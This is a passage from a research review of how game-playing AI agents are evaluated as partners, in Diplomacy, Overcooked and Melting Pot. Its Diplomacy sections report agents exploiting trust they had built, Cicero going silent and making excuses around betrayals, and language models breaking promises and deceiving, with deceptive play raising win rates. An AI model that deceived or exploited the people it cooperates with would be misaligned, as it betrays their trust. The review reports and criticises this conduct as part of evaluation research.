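Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The agents were the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which the researchers had trained as an approximate best response to the human-imitating policy. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranks below come from Elo ratings and cover the 43 participants, people and agents, who played at least five games.

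| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are again one standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA has a standard error of about 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DORA's 13 percent is statistically indistinguishable from an equal one-seventh share, so it performed about average in this group, although the same algorithm had beaten top players in the two-player game.

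The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot, as the researchers acknowledge. The tournament is therefore good evidence that an agent benefits from knowing how people play, but weaker evidence for Diplodocus's way of using that knowledge.

A high score in Diplomacy also doesn't show that an agent was good to its allies. The researchers asked three expert players to review anonymised games and judge strength and cooperation separately. All three said they would most like to work with a version of Diplodocus, and all criticised DORA. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, and another thought it failed to support potential allies in useful ways. But the experts disagreed about the winner, Diplodocus-High. One called its ability to cooperate low and wrote that it "shows little care for cooperation",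 while another rated it good.

In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later agent, recalls a game against Diplodocus. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where this had no tactical use, as human players do to propose an alliance. When Zijlstra began to work with it and left a position slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack". It had learned a human convention well enough for a person to understand and trust it, which is useful in a partner, but it then exploited that trust.

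### Cicero: winning and communicating

Cicero, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, plays the full game with messages in English. A planning system chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this evaluation measured only winning, so it could not show whether Cicero owed its success to diplomacy or tactics.

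They first ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. In a third of the games the three wrote freely, in another third only messages about game actions went through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best of these conditions added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The content of the messages therefore made almost no difference to the results. But because all the players were copies of Cicero, the experiment can't show how much its messages help it when it plays with people.

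Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. Its tactical advantage is still clear from the supply centres. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres when it played Austria, while people playing Austria averaged 1.0.

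To measure communication separately, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. Software then extracted proposed moves from the messages and compared them with the plans and the final orders. It counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move but didn't order it. It counted persuasion as successful if a player ordered a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

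| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

Cicero tried to persuade about as often per message as people did, but it persuaded people only half as often as they persuaded each other, a weakness that its win rate did not show.

The paper's title describes "less cooperation", which the figures support only in part. Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, but the figures certainly don't show Cicero to be the less reliable ally. People nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages and in 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, in about 5 percent of their messages to it and 2 percent of those to each other.

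Suspicion may explain part of the difference in persuasion. The players knew that programs were taking part and became good at spotting them as a game went on, so they may have rejected some suggestions because they came from a program. The difference still matters on a human team, because a program is not much use as a partner if people ignore its good advice.

A count of broken promises also misses what a player leaves unsaid. Zijlstra explains in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, but a filter blocked messages that would hurt its position. When Cicero decided to attack someone, it often stopped writing to them. After a move that an ally would resent, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it.

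### Language models since 2025

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training, and most tests rank them by results. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues criticize evaluations of negotiating programs in general for the same focus on results. They compared how models and people used tactics such as reassurance, compliments and sharing information in their messages, and found that training on human messages made the models' style more human. They did not test whether this made the models better players or allies.

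Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of one small model. The score adds the years a model survives, the supply centres it holds and a bonus for an early win, so it measures only the model's own success. In a side study of four models, they used another language model to find promises in the messages and check them against the sender's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, but their game scores were too close to tell apart, at 39.5 ± 2.7 and 40.6 ± 3.7. The scores therefore don't show which model kept more of its promises, which would matter to someone choosing an ally. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

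Talking doesn't always help a model to win, either. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer supply centres when the players could negotiate, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. *SPIN-Bench* also found that the models' messages nearly always matched their stated objectives, which is some evidence of consistency but little evidence that an ally benefits.

Other experiments change the game or have one model play every side. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than units. It has no single winner, and players who keep the peace can all do well, so its scores reward cooperation more directly. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), instances of Claude Opus 4.6 with different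 character descriptions play all seven sides of a similar game. This is close to self-play and involves no human partner.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified variant of the board game Risk, in which four players with secret goals make deals that nobody has to keep. Forty people played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers recorded win rates and the share of agreements that each side kept. People kept 65.4 percent and the models 70.2 percent on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people, at 77.7 percent. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that people were significantly less reliable than the models.

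Gemini 3.1 Pro also sent deceptive messages in 31.2 percent of its negotiations, judging by its recorded reasoning, compared with a model average of 20.2 percent. A partner can therefore keep most of its agreements and still mislead. In further games played only by models, O'Neill and colleagues instructed some models to deceive when necessary, and those models' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. A developer who selected for win rate in this game would have chosen the more deceptive agent.

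## Overcooked: self-play agents paired with people

In Diplomacy, a player's allies are also rivals, so a player may do well without cooperating well. Overcooked is a common-payoff game in which two cooks share a kitchen, so the players are not rivals. Researchers have used it widely to study how programs work with people.

### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll and colleagues' task is a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. On each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them, and both players see the whole kitchen.

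There are five layouts:

- Cramped Room is a tight shared space where the players easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a separate room. One is close to the serving counter and the other has the onions next to the pots, so the pair does best if each takes the work that suits their room.
- Coordination Ring is a circular corridor. The players can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions.
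- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither player can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop. Each player can carry onions all the way round, but it is quicker to pass them across the counter in the middle.

Outside Forced Coordination, a high team score may come partly from one strong cook.

### Training with a model of human play

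Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left between 12 and 17 recordings per layout. They split each layout's recordings at random into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloning model on each. Agents could train with the first model. The researchers kept the second, called the human proxy, for testing, so that no agent could do well just by learning the quirks of its training partner.

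Both models were crude. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so an added rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. Pairs of these models scored well below an average human pair in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Three of the agents in the experiment used no human data. One learned by ordinary self-play. Another learned in a population of three, in which the worst agent was regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best. The third was a planner that computed the best joint plan for both players, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. The human-aware agent started with self-play and gradually switched to training with the first human model. The experiment also tested a planner that used this model, and the model itself as a player.

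Each agent played 400-step games with the human proxy. The self-play and population agents scored very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the proxy, struggling to match even the model that imitated people. The human-aware agent scored higher with the proxy than either of them.

Carroll and colleagues watched the games to see what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. If its partner started filling the bottom one, the agent stood still and waited for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would go in one direction on each part of the task. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave in. The human-aware agent used both pots, and it often followed its partner's choice of route when carrying onions.

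### Separating human error from failure to coordinate

An agent's score can drop with a human partner even if the agent coordinates well, because people are slower than trained programs and even an ideal partner couldn't fully make up for that. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the human proxy they used for testing. They call this agent's score the "gold standard", an estimate of the best that any agent could achieve with that proxy.

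Suppose a self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 90 with the proxy, while the gold-standard agent scores 150 with the proxy. (These numbers are invented.) The lost points then divide into two parts:

200 − 150 = 50 points lost to the proxy's own limits

150 − 90 = 60 points lost because the agent did not coordinate with it

In the experiment, the gold standard was lower than the self-play score, so human error explained some of the drop. But the self-play agents scored well below the gold standard too, and human error can't explain that gap. The human-aware agent came closer to the gold standard, and the remaining gap reflects the differences between the two human models.

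The division is approximate, because the gold-standard agent is a trained program and may not be the best possible partner. The self-play score isn't always an upper limit either. In one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent scored higher with the proxy than with its own copy, probably because the proxy had learned a role that self-play had not.

### The effect was weaker with real people

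Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with either a self-play, population or human-aware agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all layouts, its advantage over the self-play agent had a p-value of 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in a hundred.

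The pattern was the same as with the proxy, but the effect was weaker. The researchers attribute this to real people adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy could not learn during a game. A test with a fixed human proxy may therefore make an inflexible agent look worse than it would with a person, because the person would adapt to the agent.

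The result also depends on which games are included. Many participants made no attempt to cook and seemed more interested in getting in the program's way. The researchers removed 41 of at most 300 games for this and other reasons. With those games included, the advantage over the population agent remained clear, but the advantage over the self-play agent had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

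People scored higher with the human-aware agent than with another person in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one seat of Asymmetric Advantages. The agent was less successful in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human model was poor.

### Fictitious Co-Play: many partners instead of human data

Recording human play is expensive, and a model trained on a few recordings is unreliable. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an agent can become a good partner without such recordings, using a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play.

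In the first stage, 32 agents learn separately by self-play, each with a different random seed. The researchers save three versions of each, which gives 96 partners: the untrained agent, the version that earns half the final reward, and the finished agent. Different seeds lead to different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, and the earlier versions add different levels of skill. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners from this collection. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

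The Fictitious Co-Play agent needed weaker partners in training. With a human proxy, it averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, but 4.7 if it had trained only with finished agents. With a partner that acted at random, leaving out the weaker training partners cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* also reports that the average with the proxy rose from 8.4 deliveries with four self-play agents in the first stage to 10.6 with 32, and hardly rose beyond that.

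In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method, in random order. They earned 10 cents per dish, which gave them a reason to cooperate. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, a population agent or a human-aware agent of the kind Carroll and colleagues had trained (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the human-aware agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). Delivery counts alone would have missed people's clear preference for the human-aware agent over the population agent, since people delivered about as many soups with both.

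Records of the games help explain the results. In layouts with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more of its time moving, which suggests it was blocked less often. One participant wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

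This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without training on human data, but weaker evidence that human data has little to offer. The human-aware agent learned from a model trained on half of just five recordings per layout, fewer than in 2019, and a better model might have produced a better partner. Strouse and colleagues also used tests with a human proxy to help decide which agents to try with people, so human recordings still influenced development.

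The method also assumes that people want what the scoring system rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where a Fictitious Co-Play agent, trained only with onion-cooking partners, spoiled the plans of a person who wanted tomato soup.

### Different conventions or unfamiliar situations?

An agent can fail with a new partner because the two follow different conventions, or because the partner creates a situation that never came up in training, such as a plate left on an unusual counter. Carroll and colleagues considered the second explanation for their results. Their human model acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this was unlikely to fully explain the results, partly because their planner could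 plan from any position but still did badly with the proxy.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures between programs. It illustrates this with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has a cat lamp and a dog lamp, and pressing it lights the one that matches the animal. The other player sees the lit lamp and names the animal. Unlike in the earlier lamp game, every lamp has a fixed meaning. Self-play agents still failed with separately trained partners, because they had only learned to read the lamps that their own copies lit. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

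To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by a modified version. At intervals during training, they paired agents in the second group with each other and saved every tenth position from those games. These agents then resumed training with copies of themselves, starting each game from a saved position. They therefore met situations that other agents had created, but never trained with those agents. The table shows average points, with each soup worth 20 points.

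| Layout | Ordinary: self-play score | Ordinary: cross-play score | Saved positions: self-play score | Saved positions: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap. Saved positions nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. This supports the argument, but the paper's claim that the gap nearly disappears in every layout is too strong, because in Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 points to 71. Players also most obviously need a convention in that layout, since they have to agree on a direction.

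Some evidence suggests that conventions matter to people too. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi, which trains with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. It was the only agent in the study to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The convention found by ordinary self-play worked well in only half the situations where the choice of convention mattered. CoMeDi seemed to succeed both because it knew several human-like conventions and because it could cope when people departed from them.

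Gessler and colleagues tested only programs, so their results don't overturn the earlier findings with people. An agent that freezes is a bad partner for a person, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when researchers use Overcooked to compare training methods, because an agent could do well just by having seen more situations, without being any better at working out what its partner knows or intends.

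### Kitchens with hidden recipes

In the original kitchens, neither player has information that the other needs. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version, OvercookedV2, in which players see only nearby squares and soups can have different recipes. Only one player can see the sign that shows the current recipe. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one can lose 20.

The new layouts come in three types, which differ in how the player who knows the recipe can share it. In Grounded Coordination, that player can give up a few points to press a button that shows the recipe to the partner. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both players learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor this feedback, so the player who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

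The table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score for the simpler layout of each type. Other-Play is the method from the lever game.

| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with saved positions | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
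| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

A negative score is worse than doing nothing. Self-play agents had invented private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and separately trained partners misread them or stopped working. Saved positions helped a good deal in Demo Cook, where an ingredient in the pot has an obvious meaning, but an agent couldn't learn another agent's private signals from them.

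In Grounded Coordination, Fictitious Co-Play had the lowest self-play score and the highest cross-play score, so a developer who chose by self-play score would have rejected the method that worked best with unfamiliar partners. But scores varied widely between pairings, and no method did well overall. Gessler and colleagues note that they used a fairly small set of partners for Fictitious Co-Play, which may have limited its performance.

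### How a 2026 study tested agents with people

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making parts of the game costly to enter. During training, a partner receives the reward

r̃ = r − α Σ 1 / (‖s − b‖ + ε)

Here r is the normal reward, s is the new state of the game, and the sum runs over a few blocked states b. The penalty grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state, α sets the penalty's size, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state has a cook in the usual corridor, the partner learns to take another route. The method gradually stops blocking states essential to the task, such as those where a cook picks up a plate. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, receives only the normal reward, and isn't told which states are blocked.

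Kang and colleagues tested seven training methods with 40 people. Each participant played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent trained by each method in each of the five original layouts. Participants didn't know which method had produced their partner, and the order varied so that practice and tiredness would not favour any method. Besides the score, the researchers measured how often the players blocked each other's movement per delivery. After each game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team".

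State blocking had the highest score in all five layouts, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for fluency. The collision measure partly depends on the score, because a team that delivers more soups has a lower figure even if it collides just as often. The ratings are therefore a useful separate check.

The study's results can also be used to compare the tests themselves. The first two columns below show averages of the scores Kang and colleagues report for the five layouts, and the last shows their count of deliveries in games with people. Of the methods not yet described, E3T trains with partners that sometimes act at random, GAMMA generates partners from a model of recorded play, and MEP rewards a group of partners for behaving differently from each other.

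| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play had the second-highest self-play score but made the fewest deliveries when paired with people. MEP agents had the lowest self-play score but made nearly twice as many deliveries with people as the ordinary self-play agents.

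The cross-play score was not a reliable guide either. It ranked Fictitious Co-Play second, but E3T and MEP both did better with people. It was more useful for identifying the worst partner, ordinary self-play, but only if the Asymmetric Advantages layout is left out. Self-play scored 499 in cross-play on that layout, which raised its average to the middle of the ranking. The delivery counts have no margins of error, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

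Cross-play scores also depend on the details of training. Kang et al. and Gessler et al. used the same software library and basic learning algorithm, but different networks and settings. In Forced Coordination, their ordinary self-play agents had almost identical self-play scores, 200 and 199, but cross-play scores of 10 and 138.

The better partners received items more often. Agents trained with state blocking received items 2.2 times a game, compared with 0.8 for Fictitious Co-Play, although the two passed items about equally often (1.4 and 1.5 times a game). In one recorded game, a person passed an ingredient across the counter to an ordinary self-play agent, which ignored it, collided with the person and kept working alone. The agent trained with state blocking took the ingredient and delivered a soup.

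## Tests against a held-out set of varied partners

Cross-play in Overcooked covers only the habits that one training method produces. A held-out set can cover more habits if the researcher fills it with programs that play in many different ways.

### The 2010 procedure

The paper in which Stone and colleagues posed the challenge of ad hoc teamwork includes a test for comparing two agents, a₀ and a₁. It needs a set of tasks D, a pool of possible teammates A, and a score for how well a team does a task. Each round has four steps:

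- Draw a task from D.
- Draw a team of at least two agents from A whose expected score reaches a set minimum.
- Remove one member at random.
- Put a₀ in the empty place and add the team's score to a₀'s total, then do the same with a₁.

After many rounds, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate. Requiring the original team to reach a minimum score excludes teams that could not do the task.

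The result holds only for that pool and those tasks. Stone and colleagues suggested starting with a narrow range of teammates and widening it as agents improved. They also let the agents know the pool in advance, but not which teammates they would get. Later held-out tests are stricter because the agent must never have trained with the test partners. Choosing teammates for the pool turned out to be the hard part, and the procedure does not specify how to do it.

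### Partners with hidden preferences

Training partners by self-play with different random seeds is an easy way to fill the held-out set, but these partners vary less than one might expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *ZSC-Eval* that partners trained by one such method, MEP, behaved alike even when their seeds, settings and network designs differed. Self-play partners are also hardly new to an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, because it learns with partners of the same kind. Hand-written partners can be more varied, but each one takes work to write.

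Hidden-Utility Self-Play takes less effort to produce varied partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced it as a training method. One player receives the game's normal reward, while the other receives a hidden reward for certain events, such as picking up a tomato. The two learn together, which produces a partner with a preference and an agent that has learned to work with that partner. Repeating this with random hidden rewards produces many different partners.

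The paper proves that for any fixed policy there is a hidden reward that makes that policy part of an equilibrium. In principle, the method can therefore produce any partner whose policy doesn't change. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner or show that rewards for a short list of events are enough to produce every such fixed-policy partner.

ZSC-Eval uses the same idea to build partners for testing. Each partner learns from the reward

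r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(s, a)

Here r is the normal reward for the players' actions a in state s, φⱼ is 1 if event j happens and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. In Overcooked, for example, the weight for taking an onion from the dispenser is −20, 0 or 10. Each partner has at most three non-zero weights, and the normal reward discourages sabotage. The other player receives only r and learns an approximate best response to the partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidates this way, leaving out any that could not deliver a single soup with their best response.

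### Choosing partners that need different help

If most of the candidate partners share a habit, an agent that copes well with that habit will look better than it is. The test therefore needs a smaller, more balanced set of partners.

Choosing partners that behave differently isn't enough, because they may need the same help. A cook who stands in a corner and a cook who wanders around with an empty dish look different, but both leave all the cooking to their teammate. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses instead. They count how often each event happens in a best response's games and write the counts as a list, θ. They then look for the set of partners whose lists have the largest determinant, a number that measures how much the lists differ. For two partners it is

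|θ₁|² |θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

This is zero if one list is a multiple of the other. Suppose the lists count the onions that the best response puts in pots and the dishes it fetches, with these invented numbers:

| Partner | Onions | Dishes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

The determinant is 16 for A and B, 144 for B and C, and 256 for A and C. A test limited to two partners would use A and C, because one needs a teammate who handles onions and the other needs a teammate who handles dishes.

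The final sets contain 20 or 30 partners, depending on the layout. They include earlier versions of some partners. Even a best response scores only about half as much with these earlier versions.

### Why the raw average misleads

Carroll and colleagues used a "gold standard" to allow for the limits of their human proxy. ZSC-Eval does the same for every test partner, with a measure called BR-Prox, short for best-response proximity. With one partner p, the score of agent a is

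BR-Prox(a, p) = J(a, p) / J(BR(p), p)

J is the expected score of the pair, and BR(p) is the approximate best response to p.

Suppose a best response scores 40 with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one. Two agents with these invented scores come out in a different order depending on the measure:

| | Score with weak partner | Score with strong partner | Average score | Average BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
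| Agent 1 | 10 | 190 | 100 | (0.25 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.60 |
| Agent 2 | 36 | 150 | 93 | (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.825 |

Agent 1 has the higher average score because it does well with the partner who can score a lot anyway. With the weak partner, it gets only a quarter of the possible points. Agent 2 gets at least three quarters of the possible points with either partner. The totals in Stone and colleagues' procedure have the same bias towards strong teams.

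With this measure, Wang and colleagues found that agents trained with existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw scores can hide this, because an expert partner raises the score even when the two players cooperate badly.

BR-Prox makes an agent look too good if training produced a poor approximate best response. Wang and colleagues also average only the middle half of the results, which makes the figure more stable but can hide complete failures. An agent that scored 0 with a fifth of the partners and 0.8 with all the others would still score 0.8 overall.

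### Does the ranking match results with people?

To check the test, Wang and colleagues collected usable data from 145 people. Each person played one-minute games with agents from seven training methods in two Overcooked layouts, in random order. The published comparison covers five of the methods: ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and COLE, which keeps adding agents to a population to overcome failures of cooperation within it.

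For each layout, the researchers ranked the methods by their results with people and compared this with the rankings from three kinds of test partner. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

rₛ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of methods, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
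|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval set | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The self-play partners were the worst predictors of results with people in both layouts. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with them but fourth with people. Ordinary self-play ranked last with all three kinds of partner, as it did with people, so even a poor set of partners was enough to identify the worst method.

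The case for ZSC-Eval over a human proxy is weaker because it rests on one layout. In Coordination Ring, the two produced the same ranking. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.10, so small differences in correlation mean little.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play may also have an unfair advantage, since it trains with partners built in much the same way as the test partners. In Coordination Ring, it ranked second under ZSC-Eval but third with people. However, it also ranked second with the human proxy, so the advantage may not explain the difference.

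Some layouts are too easy to show much difference between methods, whichever partners are used. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play did well, and ZSC-Eval found little difference between the methods. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues added recipes or made the players share more of the kitchen. In a three-player football task, ordinary self-play scored 0.20, while the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. Most of those six had overlapping margins of error.

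### Melting Pot: partners with their own interests

Partners in Overcooked share a goal, even if they have odd preferences about how to reach it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extended the held-out design to games in which players' interests partly conflict. In one of these, Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Everyone benefits from a clean river but would rather harvest while somebody else cleans it.

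Melting Pot lets agents train in each game without limit, but never with the "background population", a group of programs kept for testing. Leibo and colleagues compare these programs to the test images in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. They also point out that a company making self-driving cars may not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so Melting Pot tests both situations. In "visitor" mode, the background players outnumber the agents under test, which often have to learn the local conventions by watching. In "resident" mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the test is whether they still cooperate when a few of the players are unfamiliar.

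*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Players have mixed motives in most of the games and only a partial view in all of them.

The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, leaving out the background players. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one measure for every game, and the total reward of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game. But a bad partner can score well on their measure. In Clean Up, a visitor who harvests while the residents clean gets a high score and leaves the residents worse off. They suggest also measuring the background players' average reward and how evenly they share it, which someone choosing a partner would need to know.

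The same problem affects one of the main findings Leibo and colleagues reported in 2021, that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own. The score counts only the tested agents' rewards, so this finding doesn't show that the more selfish agents were better for the unfamiliar players.

### When the partner is out of sight

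*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined selected partners with partial information. It used Overcooked and a similar game about making burritos, but let each player see only a small window around itself. The burrito window was 7 × 7 squares. In one layout, a 3 × 3 window would always have hidden the partner, and the largest windows would have hidden very little.

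The PIP agent keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. Like GAMMA, it trains with generated partners. A third method, GOAT, searches for generated partners that the agent has trouble working with.

The researchers trained 60 candidate partners for Overcooked and 24 for each burrito layout, where the candidates had preferences for or against tasks such as washing plates and chopping ingredients. They chose 12 for each layout by comparing best responses, as in ZSC-Eval. They also ran Coop Mining, a Melting Pot game, with its three official test programs: one that cooperates, one that doesn't and one that does both. A player can mine iron alone for 1 point, but gold gives both players 8 points if they mine the same piece within three steps of each other.

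The table shows average rewards, plus or minus one standard error. The last column shows the reward for the best of six other methods in the burrito game and the better of two elsewhere.

| Test | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Burrito: Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 |
| Burrito: Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 |
| Burrito: Forced Coordination | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 |
| Burrito: Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 |
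| Overcooked: Counter Circuit | 402.3 ± 3.8 | 349.6 ± 5.1 |
| Melting Pot: Coop Mining | 213.5 ± 11.2 | 171.3 ± 5.2 |

PIP has the highest average everywhere, but its lead is far too small to be meaningful in Forced Coordination, the only burrito layout in which neither player can finish a dish alone. The evidence is stronger elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues switched off PIP's estimates about its partner, its score dropped most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

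The researchers note that their partners differ a lot in skill, yet they report average rewards rather than BR-Prox. The results may therefore reflect performance with the skilled partners more than with the weak ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested three of the agents in the burrito game with 66 people, who had the same limited view. Each person played for two minutes with each agent. The average reward was 476 with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 people ranked PIP first. Scores with the held-out partners had therefore correctly predicted which agent would do best with people, though PIP's lead was so large that this was not a hard test.

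In these kitchens, the information hidden from each player is mostly where the partner is and what it is doing. Unlike in the lamp game, neither player starts with a fact that it has to signal to the other. A good result here is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn a person's conventions for giving hints.

### Can a set of programs stand in for people?

Nobody knows whether any set of programs covers the ways people play. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their partners may not fully represent the ones an agent will meet. The list of events is written by a person, who can't think of everything. A fixed preference can describe a person who avoids onions, but not one who gets tired or changes their mind about the agent halfway through a game.

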